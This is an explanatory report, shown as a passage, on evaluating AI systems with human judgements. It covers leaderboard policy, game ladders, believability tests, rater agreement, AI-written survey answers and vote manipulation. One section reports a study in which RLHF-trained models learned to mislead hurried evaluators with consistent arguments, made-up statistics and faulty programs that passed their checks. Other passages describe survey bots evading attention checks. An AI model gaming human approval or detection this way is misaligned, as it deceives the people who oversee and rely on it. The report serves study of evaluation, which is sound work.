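The complaint that the policy was secret is only partly fair. LMSYS (2024) had publicly offered anonymous tests of unreleased models more than a year earlier. But after the criticism, LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear on this point.

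### What Arena has changed

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since 30 April 2026, can be compared with the five changes that Singh and colleagues asked for:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
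| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Companies get private results and may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | Any company may test several, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of company-owned and freely downloadable models | Arena may retire old or outclassed models, with no quotas |
| Choose pairs mainly to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with more for new and leading ones |
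| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has fully adopted only the last of these. Its sampling is more even than it was when LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gave the top ten models three times the weight of some others. Arena still allows testing many variants and publishing one. Preliminary scores therefore warrant caution, especially when the lead is small.

Retired models also make it harder to compare old systems with new ones. People's questions change over time, and a model that has left the site keeps a score based on old questions and old opponents. People's standards change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had not changed. Among 14 pairs of models that visitors saw often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent.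 The share also rose when the researchers followed the same voters over time.

People's choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of decisive votes. A developer who asks people whether an answer is acceptable may therefore see a product's ratings fall even though the product hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues suggest including a few unchanged models in every round and measuring the others against them.

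### Anonymous games on a public ladder

A voter can reward an answer that only looks right, but in a competitive game an agent has to beat its human opponent, which is harder to do through style alone.

In 2019, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the public StarCraft II ladder, a ranking system that matches players of similar strength. Blizzard, the game's publisher, let players in Europe opt in to a chance of facing the program in ordinary ranked matches, but nobody told them which opponent it was. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three races and finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked players.

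Rating a program on a ladder of human players takes fewer games than the number of votes needed to separate two closely matched chatbots, because the human players already have ratings and the question is usually broad, such as whether the program plays like an expert or an average player. On the 400-point scale, 50 games against well-matched opponents give a margin of error of about 100 points, which is enough to answer such a question.

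Anonymity keeps the games close to normal, because players who know they are facing a program may try odd tactics that they would never use against a person. But an anonymous test can also miss weaknesses, because people who don't know what they are facing cannot study it. A long match against a known opponent, like Niemeijer's against the Stratego program, is more likely to expose a flaw, so a program could lose such a match even if it ranked above nearly everyone on a ladder.

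Players who opt in may be keener or more experimental than average. Using the ladder's existing ratings helps, because the program's credit then depends on the strength of its actual opponents.

### Human scores as a yardstick

Evaluators can also have people and programs play the same game separately, then compare their scores. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI GAMESTORE* with 100 simple video games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam. They recruited 106 people, who each played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes per game. Nobody returned to a game later, so the test measured how well people picked up a new game.

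Seven AI models from 2025 played the same games for two minutes of game time. They reacted too slowly to play live, so each game paused every second while the model looked at recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its next moves. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each of the 100 games to 100. To get a model's overall score, they raised every score below 1 to 1 and then took the geometric mean, which is the hundredth root of the product of the 100 scores. The best model's overall score was 8.5, but this doesn't mean that it did 8.5 per cent as well as a person in a typical game. A model that matched the median person in 65 games and failed completely in the other 35 would get only about 20, or about 9 if the lowest possible score were 0.1 instead of 1.

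The models' results did split in this way. They made almost no progress in 30 to 40 per cent of the games and usually reached 10 to 30 per cent of the human level in the rest, though they beat the median person in a few easy games. A developer can learn more from this split than from the overall score, but several newer generations have since replaced the models tested.

Although 106 people took part, the comparison has little human data on each game. They played 1,060 times in total, or about 11 times per game, so a few unusually good or bad players could shift the median for a single game. The average over the 100 games is more reliable, but measuring human performance on one particular game would need more players.

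### Asking players whether an opponent is human

Many game developers would rather have computer opponents that seem human than ones that win. The 2K BotPrize was a competition for humanlike bots, or computer-controlled players, in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (2021) describes how the competition's rules changed.

In the first two competitions, each judge played a ten-minute match with one bot and one person, then rated how human each seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. To pass, a bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges. In 2010, the organisers made judging part of the game by giving every player a gun for tagging opponents as human or bot. A correct tag killed the target, and a wrong one killed the shooter.

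This gave players a new way to score and a reason to behave strangely. A player who wanted to use the gun might stop fighting to watch how an opponent moved, or move oddly to see whether the opponent responded. The bot then faced a kind of test that would never happen in an ordinary match. The organisers later removed the instant result and let players change their minds, so a wrong guess no longer killed anyone or revealed the answer.

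In 2012, two bots won by being judged human about 52 per cent of the time, while the human players were judged human only about 40 per cent of the time. One winner, MirrorBot, copied the movements of the player facing it. Copying works well on a player who is testing whether an opponent is human, but it may not make a better opponent for someone who just wants to play. A believability test also needs real people among the opponents, because without their scores for comparison, a bot with 52 per cent would look barely convincing.

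In the 2021 study, 16 engineering students were told only that the experiment was about video games, so that judging the opponent would not change how they played. The question about the opponent appeared among others about the music, the map and the length of the match. Eleven students guessed the purpose anyway, and five said they had changed how they played.

In a second experiment, 60 people from the French AI research community openly judged three bots and one human opponent each. The ten best judges identified all four opponents correctly, while the ten worst got at least three wrong. The best judges tended to play every day and to like shooting or action games. A bot's result can therefore depend on who judges it, so developers should choose judges who resemble the intended players.

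For a third experiment, the researchers let people play normally and report suspected bots through a form like those found in many online games. A bot that draws more reports counts as less believable. This method interferes least with play, but a lack of reports is hard to interpret because players may not notice a bot or may not care enough to report it. The number of reports a bot receives is useful only when compared with the number real people receive.

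Judging also changes how people talk. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which each judge talked to a person and a chatbot at the same time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to act like a particular kind of young person, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions. The result therefore depended on both the model and its instructions. It also came from conversations meant to identify the machine. Someone asking for help with a tax form would talk differently and might value other qualities.

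### Matching the test to the claim

The right test depends on what the developer wants to be able to say:

| Claim | Suitable test | Points to check |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer this chatbot's answers | Blind votes | Number of votes, style, who voted and what they asked |
| It plays better than most people | Anonymous games on a public ladder | Who opted in, how fast the program can act |
| Experts cannot find a way to beat it | Long matches against people who know what they are facing | How much time they have to practise |
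| It learns new games as well as people do | Separate play with equal game time | People per game, how the scores are combined |
| Players take it for a person | Believability test with real people among the opponents | Whether judging changes the play, how experienced the judges are |

None of these tests measures whether an opponent is enjoyable, since a bot can win or pass for human and still be dull. To find out, a developer could let each player try two versions in random order, without knowing which is which, and then ask which one they would rather play again. Fifty players are just about enough to detect a preference if about 64 per cent favour the same version, but if the true figure is 51 per cent, it would take thousands, and hardly any of them would notice the difference.

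## Checking whether the judgements can be trusted

A developer who collects ratings, votes or games assumes that people understood the question, tried to answer it and were able to. An evaluator can check these assumptions in roughly the order below, starting with checks that need only the answers already collected.

### Do people agree?

When two people judge the same items, the percentage on which they agree can look better than it is, because they will sometimes agree by accident. Suppose two people mark 100 chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and each accepts 90. If they had marked at random in those proportions, they would both accept about 81 replies and both reject 1, so they would agree on 82. If they actually agree on 88, they have done only a little better than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

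$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.33$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha instead compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$: $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. It works with any number of raters, even if some skip items, and it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. *GameLabel-10K* (2024), a study of picture comparisons by players of a mobile game, cites an earlier Facebook game for labelling videos whose players reached an alpha of 0.702, which means they disagreed about 30 per cent as much as they would have by chance.

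Two people choosing between two answers shown in random order would agree by chance about 50 per cent of the time. The graduate students who checked Arena's votes agreed with one another 79 to 90 per cent of the time, which, leaving out ties, gives a kappa of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

Low agreement may mean that people made mistakes or that they like different things. Averaging can remove the mistakes, but it also hides real differences of taste, as with the mask and the landscape. Asking the same people the same question again, after long enough for them to forget their first answer, can help separate the two. Suppose they repeat their own choice 82 per cent of the time. That is the rate we would expect if each answer had a 10 per cent chance of being a mistake, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If everyone had the same taste, two different people would also agree 82 per cent of the time. If they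 agree only 66 per cent of the time, mistakes cannot explain the difference, and about a quarter of pairs of people must have different tastes. If someone misunderstands the question the same way both times, the error will still look like taste.

Asking people to explain their scores also helps. *Online Playtesting With Crowdsourcing*, by Brühlmann, Mekler and Schmid, describes paying strangers to try the shooting game *Super Hot*. Some gave it very low scores, and the researchers learned only from a comment box that these people disliked violent games. Dismissing their scores as careless would have thrown away honest opinions, though perhaps not those of the game's intended audience.

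A third method is to mix in questions that have a clear right answer. In *GameLabel-10K*, players saw a written description and two computer-generated pictures, and chose the picture that fitted better. In the control pairs, one picture came from a different description. Players chose correctly 74 per cent of the time on average. The game removed those who did badly, so the average label came from a player with 83 per cent accuracy. That is not very good for such an easy question, since a player who knew the answer about two-thirds of the time and guessed otherwise would score the same. The researchers suspected that many players did not read the description properly.

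### Does asking more people help?

If raters make mistakes independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single rater. Three raters who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority when all three are right, or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

Five such raters reach 84 per cent. This depends on different people making mistakes on different items.

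Suppose instead that a fifth of the items contain a trap, such as a confident answer with a false date, that catches everyone. On the remaining items, each rater is right 87.5 per cent of the time. A single rater is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority behaves differently:

| Raters per item | Correct majority, independent mistakes (%) | Correct majority, a fifth of items fool everyone (%) |
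|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 78 | 77 |
| 5 | 84 | 79 |
| 25 | 98 | 80 |

With three raters, the two situations are almost impossible to tell apart. With 25, the majority is still wrong about every trap. The raters agree perfectly on those items, so a high kappa doesn't show that their judgements are correct. Traps can only be found by checking against something other than the raters' opinions, such as by looking up the date.

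In *GameLabel-10K*, players often struggled with descriptions that mentioned obscure celebrities, historical figures or unfamiliar styles of art. Adding more players would probably not help much if hardly any of them had heard of the person in the picture.

### Did people try?

Control questions also catch people who click without looking. Questionnaires can include an instruction such as "Respond with 'strongly agree' for this item". Brühlmann and colleagues also suggest looking for unusual response times and asking people outright whether their answers should count.

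Random clicking pulls results towards an even split. If 10 per cent of voters choose at random, a true preference of 60 per cent appears as 59 per cent. This would rarely change the winner of a direct comparison, but agents next to each other in a long ranking are often much more closely matched. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case study in which replacing 10 per cent of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

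NORC, a survey research organisation, notes in a review that honest people who make little effort can look like frauds, and that strict rules for removing people who fail checks may exclude groups prone to lapses of attention. The people running an evaluation can reduce the temptation to remove inconvenient answers by fixing the exclusion rule before they see the results, then reporting the results with and without the exclusions.

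### Did a person write the answer?

People paid by the task earn more if an AI model does the work for them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early measurement of this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an older study. The program attributed 33 to 46 per cent of the 46 new summaries to AI, depending on how certain it was required to be. They also recorded keystrokes to check the program's results. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the program classed all five as human at the stricter setting.

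In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) describe a larger follow-up on Prolific, another site for paid research tasks, where about 30 per cent of workers used AI. They roughly halved that share by asking people not to use AI and making it harder to copy the text. The AI-written summaries were more alike than the human ones but kept more of the important keywords, so an evaluator who checked only for quality would have preferred them. That would be a problem if the purpose were to find out what people think rather than to get good summaries.

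In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program to answer surveys in place of a person. It took on an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

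This showed what such a program could do, but not how many were taking surveys. Later measurements differ widely, largely because they count different things:

| What counted | Mechanical Turk (%) | Other platforms (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A program answering by itself | 11–16 | 1 or less |
| Failing any of five AI-detection tests | 41 | 6–20 |
| Written answers that showed signs of AI help | over 80 | under 10 (Prolific only) |

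The lowest figures are from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), which tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Even the programs it caught resembled traditional survey bots more than new AI agents. Gordon, a researcher on the study, told Retraction Watch that the programs' answers showed "low consistency, low comprehension, low honesty" (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms had an effect several times larger than that of AI.

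The middle row comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people they met in person. Only five tests flagged many of the agents and almost none of the people, and more than 16 per cent of the people failed some of the other tests. If the researchers hadn't met those people, they could have mistaken them for AI. Even on the five good tests, a failure may come from a person who looked up or pasted an answer.

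The last row is from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025. It relied mainly on signs such as pasting and had no independent way to confirm that a particular answer came from AI. The surveys used different people and questions, so the rows cannot simply be subtracted from one another, but the rows suggest that people getting help from AI are a more common problem than programs working alone.

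That may be changing. Jonathan Robinson of the survey company CloudResearch reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that the company has begun to detect fully autonomous AI agents on its platforms. Zhang and colleagues found that such agents still had trouble with tests they hadn't seen. The researchers' tests caught every agent that worked alone, including ones with an improved version of Westwood's instructions, except one whose designer knew all the tests in advance. That agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, while people were paid $1 to take it. Varying the tests is therefore a good defence, at least while agents remain this expensive.

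AI answers can change a survey's result as well as add noise. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether it was ethical to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people they met. After they removed the suspected AI answers, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the other group's.

Asking people not to use AI sometimes works. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among 50 people on Prolific whom they had asked to avoid it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well and lowered the quality of the answers. Blocking also removes one of the best clues to AI use, because researchers can no longer see who pasted.

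Researchers often still rely on their own impressions to spot AI-written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowds for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, most often because of the style or because someone finished unusually fast. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.

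Most of this evidence concerns written answers and questionnaires. Choosing the better of two pictures takes a second or two, so raters gain little by asking an AI model to do it. They are much more likely to be tempted when comparing two long essays. Asking raters to explain their choices can reveal differences of taste, but they can easily have AI write the explanations.

### Could a few votes change the result?

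On a public site, some people may vote dishonestly to promote a product or damage a rival. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that roughly a thousand such votes could alter the ranking in an offline copy of Chatbot Arena, even though the site hides the models' names until people have voted. The paper also cites a study in which a few hundred votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

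The usual defences are to make voters log in, limit how often they can vote, block automated traffic and look for accounts with suspicious voting patterns. The researchers who tested the offline copy worked with Arena's developers on such defences and estimated that these made an attack substantially more expensive. Honest votes also dilute dishonest ones, but this helps least when two models are nearly tied.

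A ranking can also depend on a few honest votes. Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and calculated the ranking again. These are some of the smallest removals they found that changed first place:

| Contest | Results removed | Total results | Share removed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003 |
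| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74 |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, models ranked 43rd and 45th beat one version of GPT-4. If the Bradley–Terry formula gives a model a 95 per cent chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up, so one careless vote on a mismatched pair can outweigh many sensible ones.

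The basketball result makes this less alarming, because removing 17 of nearly 110,000 NBA games changed the best team even though nobody thinks that NBA scores come from careless judges. A small number in the table mostly shows that first and second place were very close. The test is useful for finding near-ties and choosing which votes to inspect, but it does not show that the votes were bad.

MT-bench was much less sensitive. It uses 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones, and experts judge the answers. It also compared only six models, so the use of experts may not fully explain the lower sensitivity.

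### Are these the right people?

Honest and careful raters can still be unrepresentative. Volunteers have time and an interest in the subject, paid panels attract people who want that kind of work, and players have chosen a particular game. *Designing Games to Collect Human-Subject Data* (Gundry, 2022) lists the difference between gamers and the general population as a threat to research that uses games. Users who press feedback buttons are also a self-selected group, as the thumbs-up figures showed.

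To check for this, an evaluator can record a few facts about each rater and calculate the result separately for each group. In this invented example, a company compares chatbots A and B:

| Group | Votes | Prefer A (%) | Share of intended users (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 35 | 800 | 60 | 50 |
| 35 and over | 200 | 35 | 50 |

Across all 1,000 votes, A wins with 55 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Weighting each group by its share of intended users gives A $0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 35 = 47.5$ per cent, which puts B ahead. But the margin of error rises to nearly 4 points because half the result now depends on the 200 older voters, so the company can't yet tell which chatbot its users prefer. It needs more votes from older people, since another thousand from younger people would barely reduce the margin.

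Weighting corrects only for facts the evaluator recorded about participants. If people over 35 who join online panels are unusually fond of technology, giving them more weight does not make them typical of their age group.

A few busy contributors cause a related problem. In *GameLabel-10K*, 16 of the 188 players supplied nearly half the labels, and one player labelled more than 2,000 pairs. The average was about 87 labels per player, with a standard deviation of 194. If tastes differ between players, an average over all the labels is about as reliable as one from

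$$\frac{188}{1 + (194/87)^2} \approx 31$$

players who all contributed equally. More labels from the same enthusiasts would not raise this number. Limiting how many labels each person can supply, or averaging each person's answers before combining them, would.

### Can people judge this at all?

When an answer is too hard for a person to judge in the time available, training on human approval can reward a model for seeming right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods and no instruction to deceive.

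The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through a freelance website, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

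For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with rewards based on votes from Chatbot Arena and another with rewards based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training (%) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after (%) |
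|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct, although people approved of them more often. In the middle row, people were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time after training, which is worse than chance. Taking a majority vote among raters could make this worse. If each rater independently had a 41.5 per cent chance of being right on every question, a majority of five would be right only about 34 per cent of the time.

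The evaluators tried as hard after the model was trained as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the increase was not caused by a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues found that the original model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, which readers noticed. The trained model's arguments were consistent and contained more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so the students depended more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of those tests. When the researchers trained models on the correct answers instead of on approval, the models improved and misled people far less often.

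The models were small by current standards, and the time limits were short. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people could judge these questions given enough time. The experiment is therefore strongest as evidence that hurried judgements are unreliable. Arena's visitors may take less than three minutes, which could help explain why they missed factual errors.

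Other researchers have tried giving raters an AI assistant that criticises an answer, writes tests for a program, breaks a task into smaller parts or argues the opposite side. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that most of these researchers had not tested the aids on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that catches obvious mistakes may not help with the ones that people miss.

Developers can mix some outputs they know are wrong into each round of judging and measure the share that people accept. If that share rises during training, the model is becoming persuasive faster than it is becoming accurate. The wrong outputs need to come from the latest version of the model, because people may still spot the clumsier mistakes of an older version.

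### Do the rules of a game change the answers?

In games, players' desire to win can conflict with the evaluator's need for honest answers. Gundry's thesis finds that games give rational players reasons to supply answers that don't serve the research. Designers usually deal with this by checking answers against known facts or other players' answers. These checks don't work for personal preferences, such as someone's favourite flavour of ice cream, and judgements about what makes a good opponent or a pleasant chatbot are often personal preferences too.

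Suppose a game shows the mask and the landscape and pays 10 coins to players who choose the same picture as their partner. Sixty per cent of people prefer the mask, and everyone knows this. A player who prefers the landscape expects 4 coins for an honest answer and 6 for choosing the mask. If all such players choose the mask, the game records perfect agreement, and the answers would get the highest score on the first check in this section, even though 40 per cent of people prefer the landscape.

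*GameLabel-10K* rewarded players for accuracy on control pairs rather than for agreement. Players labelled five pairs at a time and earned more in-game currency the more control pairs they got right. This gave them a reason to learn the task, but the control pairs were fairly easy to recognise because one picture had nothing to do with the description. A player who saw two suitable pictures could guess that the pair did not affect the reward and tap either one, so high accuracy on the control pairs does not guarantee care with the pairs that the researchers wanted judged. Less obvious control pairs would be better, though they might also penalise honest differences of taste.

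The researchers also had to remove the option to call a tie, because some players chose it by default even when one picture was clearly better. Players with no preference then had to record one anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers let several players label the same pair, since votes should split roughly evenly when people find both pictures equally good. But only about 1,100 of the roughly 6,800 pairs received more than one label.

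Gundry argues that a different kind of game design can solve the problem. In *Galactic Arms Race*, for example, players could use the weapon they picked up, so they had no reason to take one they didn't want, although their choice did not reveal why they wanted it.

### Which faults more data cures

More answers reduce random error but leave a consistent bias unchanged. If $b$ is the bias, $s$ is the typical random error of one answer and $n$ is the number of independent answers, the typical error of the average is

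$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

In a vote between two closely matched systems, the standard deviation of a single vote, $s$, is about 50 percentage points. With a bias of 5 points, 100 votes give a typical error of 7.1 points, and 10,000 votes reduce it only to 5.0. If the evaluator instead cuts the bias to 2 points and collects 500 votes, the error is 3.0.

More data corrects for accidental clicks and unlucky samples. It also helps when some people click at random, although the measured gap between agents stays smaller than the real one. If a few enthusiasts dominate the results, the evaluation needs more participants, not just more answers. Dishonest votes lose influence as honest ones accumulate, unless the attacker adds votes just as quickly.

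Collecting more answers of the same kind does not correct for mistakes that participants share, an unrepresentative panel, AI-written answers, convincing falsehoods or a game that rewards the wrong choice. It shrinks the margin of error around a wrong result, which makes the result look more trustworthy. To address these problems, money for another thousand votes is usually better spent on finding different people, giving them more time or checking a sample of their answers against the facts.

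## What judgements cost and what the judges are paid

Whether another thousand votes are worth buying depends on their price, and what the voters receive is only part of it. A planner needs the cost per usable judgement, which is everything spent on collecting judgements divided by the number that pass the checks:

$$c = \frac{B + S + R + W(1+f)}{N \times u}$$

Here $B$ is the cost of building and running the test, $S$ is the cost of screening people and checking their answers, $R$ is the cost of recruiting them, and $W$ is what they are paid. Websites that supply paid raters usually add a fee, which is a share $f$ of those payments. $N$ is the number of judgements collected and $u$ is the share that is usable.

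Published prices often cover little more than $W$. Lehman and Miikkulainen's price of five cents for nine ratings comes to about half a cent per rating, but it leaves out the time they spent building the task.

### Two budgets for the same test

Suppose a game studio has two versions of a computer opponent. It wants 1,800 people to play both, for ten minutes altogether, and say which they would rather play again. It can put the game on a public website and advertise it, or pay raters $2.50 each, which is $15 an hour. All the figures are invented:

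| Item | Volunteers | Paid raters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Building the test | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Hosting | $1,500 | – |
| Screening and checking | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Advertising | $3,000 | – |
| Payments to raters | – | $5,000 |
| Website's fee (30%) | – | $1,500 |
| Total | $26,500 | $11,500 |
| Judgements collected | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Usable judgements | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Cost per usable judgement | $14.72 | $6.39 |

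The volunteers are unpaid but still cost more than twice as much. They take part only if the game is attractive and runs properly on their own computers, so the studio has to finish it to a higher standard. Two in five then either leave before playing both versions or fail a check.

A larger test would favour volunteers, because most of the cost of using them is fixed. Each additional usable judgement costs about $1.67 in advertising for volunteers and $3.61 in payments and fees for paid raters. The total costs are equal at about 9,500 usable judgements. At 20,000, volunteers would cost $2.84 per judgement and paid raters $3.86. This assumes that advertising keeps bringing in players at the same price, which is optimistic, since the people keenest on such a game will probably respond first.

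With 1,800 judgements, the margin of error on the preferred share is about 2.3 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many judgements and raises the paid budget from $11,500 to $31,000. The extra $19,500 is worth spending only if the added precision could change which version the studio releases.

The budgets also assume that each judgement comes from a different person. If a few enthusiasts supply most of the judgements, as in *GameLabel-10K*, dividing the total cost by the number of judgements makes the price look much lower than it really is.

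### Players against paid workers

*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) directly compared the quality of players' contributions with that of paid ones. The researchers began with about 111,000 lines of dialogue that 1,052 Mechanical Turk workers had written for characters in LIGHT, a medieval fantasy world. They trained chatbots on these lines, put the chatbots into a free online game and advertised the game.

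Each player received a character, a backstory and a location, then role-played a conversation with a character controlled by a chatbot. Each side spoke six times. Another model awarded stars based on how well each of the player's lines suited the situation, and players could collect badges and climb a leaderboard. After a conversation, they could wait there for a new partner, move to a new location, switch characters or stop playing.

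The researchers used the players' lines to train the next chatbots, assuming that an engaged player writes a good line even when replying to a bad one. Each player's decision to carry on or stop also served as a judgement of the chatbot. The game picked a chatbot at random for each conversation, so the researchers could compare chatbots by the share of players who carried on, which they called the continue rate.

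When the researchers stopped collecting data for the study, 13,188 people had played. On average, each had written about 18 lines in three conversations. To find out what those lines were worth, the researchers trained chatbots on different sets of dialogue and tested whether they could pick a player's real next line from 20 options:

| Training dialogue | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---:|
| All the paid workers' lines | 80.6 |
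| The same number of players' lines | 83.6 |
| All the players' lines | 86.0 |
| An equal mix of paid workers' and players' lines | 87.2 |

The researchers did not pay the players, so the only collection cost they counted was advertising. Per line of dialogue, this was a fifth of what they paid workers. Reaching 80.6 per cent with paid dialogue cost more than eight times as much as with players' dialogue. This gap is wider than the fivefold difference in cost per line because each player's line was also more useful. Together, the two ratios imply that fewer than 70,000 lines from players improved the chatbot as much as 111,000 from paid workers.

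Very little of the players' dialogue was unusable, so $u$ in the formula was close to 1, at least for training. Removing the conversations with the lowest star totals lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.1 to 86.7 per cent. A bored player can leave a free game, whereas a bored worker has to finish the task to get paid.

### What the eightfold saving leaves out

The comparison excludes the cost of building and running the game. If a paid line costs 25 cents, a player's line costs 5 cents and the game costs $50,000 to build, the savings would cover the building cost after 250,000 lines, slightly more than the study collected. The researchers also needed the paid workers' dialogue to train the first chatbots, so a team starting from nothing would have to pay for both that dialogue and the game.

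Players and paid workers also wrote differently. Players used "u" 28 times as often, "smiles" 13 times as often and "stab" more than 8 times as often, while paid workers wrote more about farms and harvests. The test behind the eightfold saving used players' conversations, so it favoured chatbots trained on players. Adding all the players' lines to the paid workers' lines raised accuracy from 81.6 to 87.6 per cent on players' conversations, but only from 87.1 to 87.7 per cent on paid workers' conversations. The saving therefore applies to a developer whose product is the game, but a developer who wants a chatbot for serious conversation can expect to save much less.

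A player wrote about six lines for each decision to carry on or stop, so a judgement cost roughly six times as much as a line. Telling the chatbots apart also took many judgements, because their continue rates all lay between 68 and 75 per cent. Training on players' dialogue raised the rate by only 1.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty of 0.7.

These judgements did reveal a difference that paid workers' overall scores did not show. The larger of two chatbots had a continue rate 3.2 points lower than the smaller one, though the researchers had expected it to do better. They then paid workers to talk to both and mark their faults. The larger chatbot contradicted itself and strayed from the subject less, and it confused its role or location in 5.3 per cent of its lines, against 9.1 per cent for the smaller one. But the workers marked 5.3 per cent of its lines as repetitive or boring, against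 2.1 per cent for the smaller one. Their overall scores for the two were almost identical, 3.69 and 3.67.

Players' freedom to leave makes their judgements of a quality such as being good company worth more than the price alone suggests. It also makes bad agents expensive to test, because players leave sooner and the developer has to advertise for more of them. Shuster and colleagues thought this fair to the players.

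### A site that paid its voters and one that didn't

Arena does not pay its voters, but it gives them free use of many chatbots. Since September 2025, it has sold AI developers and other companies detailed reports on how models perform with its users. This service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $30 million a year in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June the rate had passed $100 million a year, and in *$100M in eight months* Arena thanked the users whose conversations and votes had made this possible. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

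Free votes still cost Arena money. Arena (2026) counted more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about 8.5 conversations per vote. If the computing for each conversation cost 3 cents, it would come to about 26 cents per vote, whoever paid for it. Some of the money Arena raised in January was for running the site. Its income is also less secure than the headline suggests, because customers pay by usage. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the chief executive acknowledged the revenue was not recurring.

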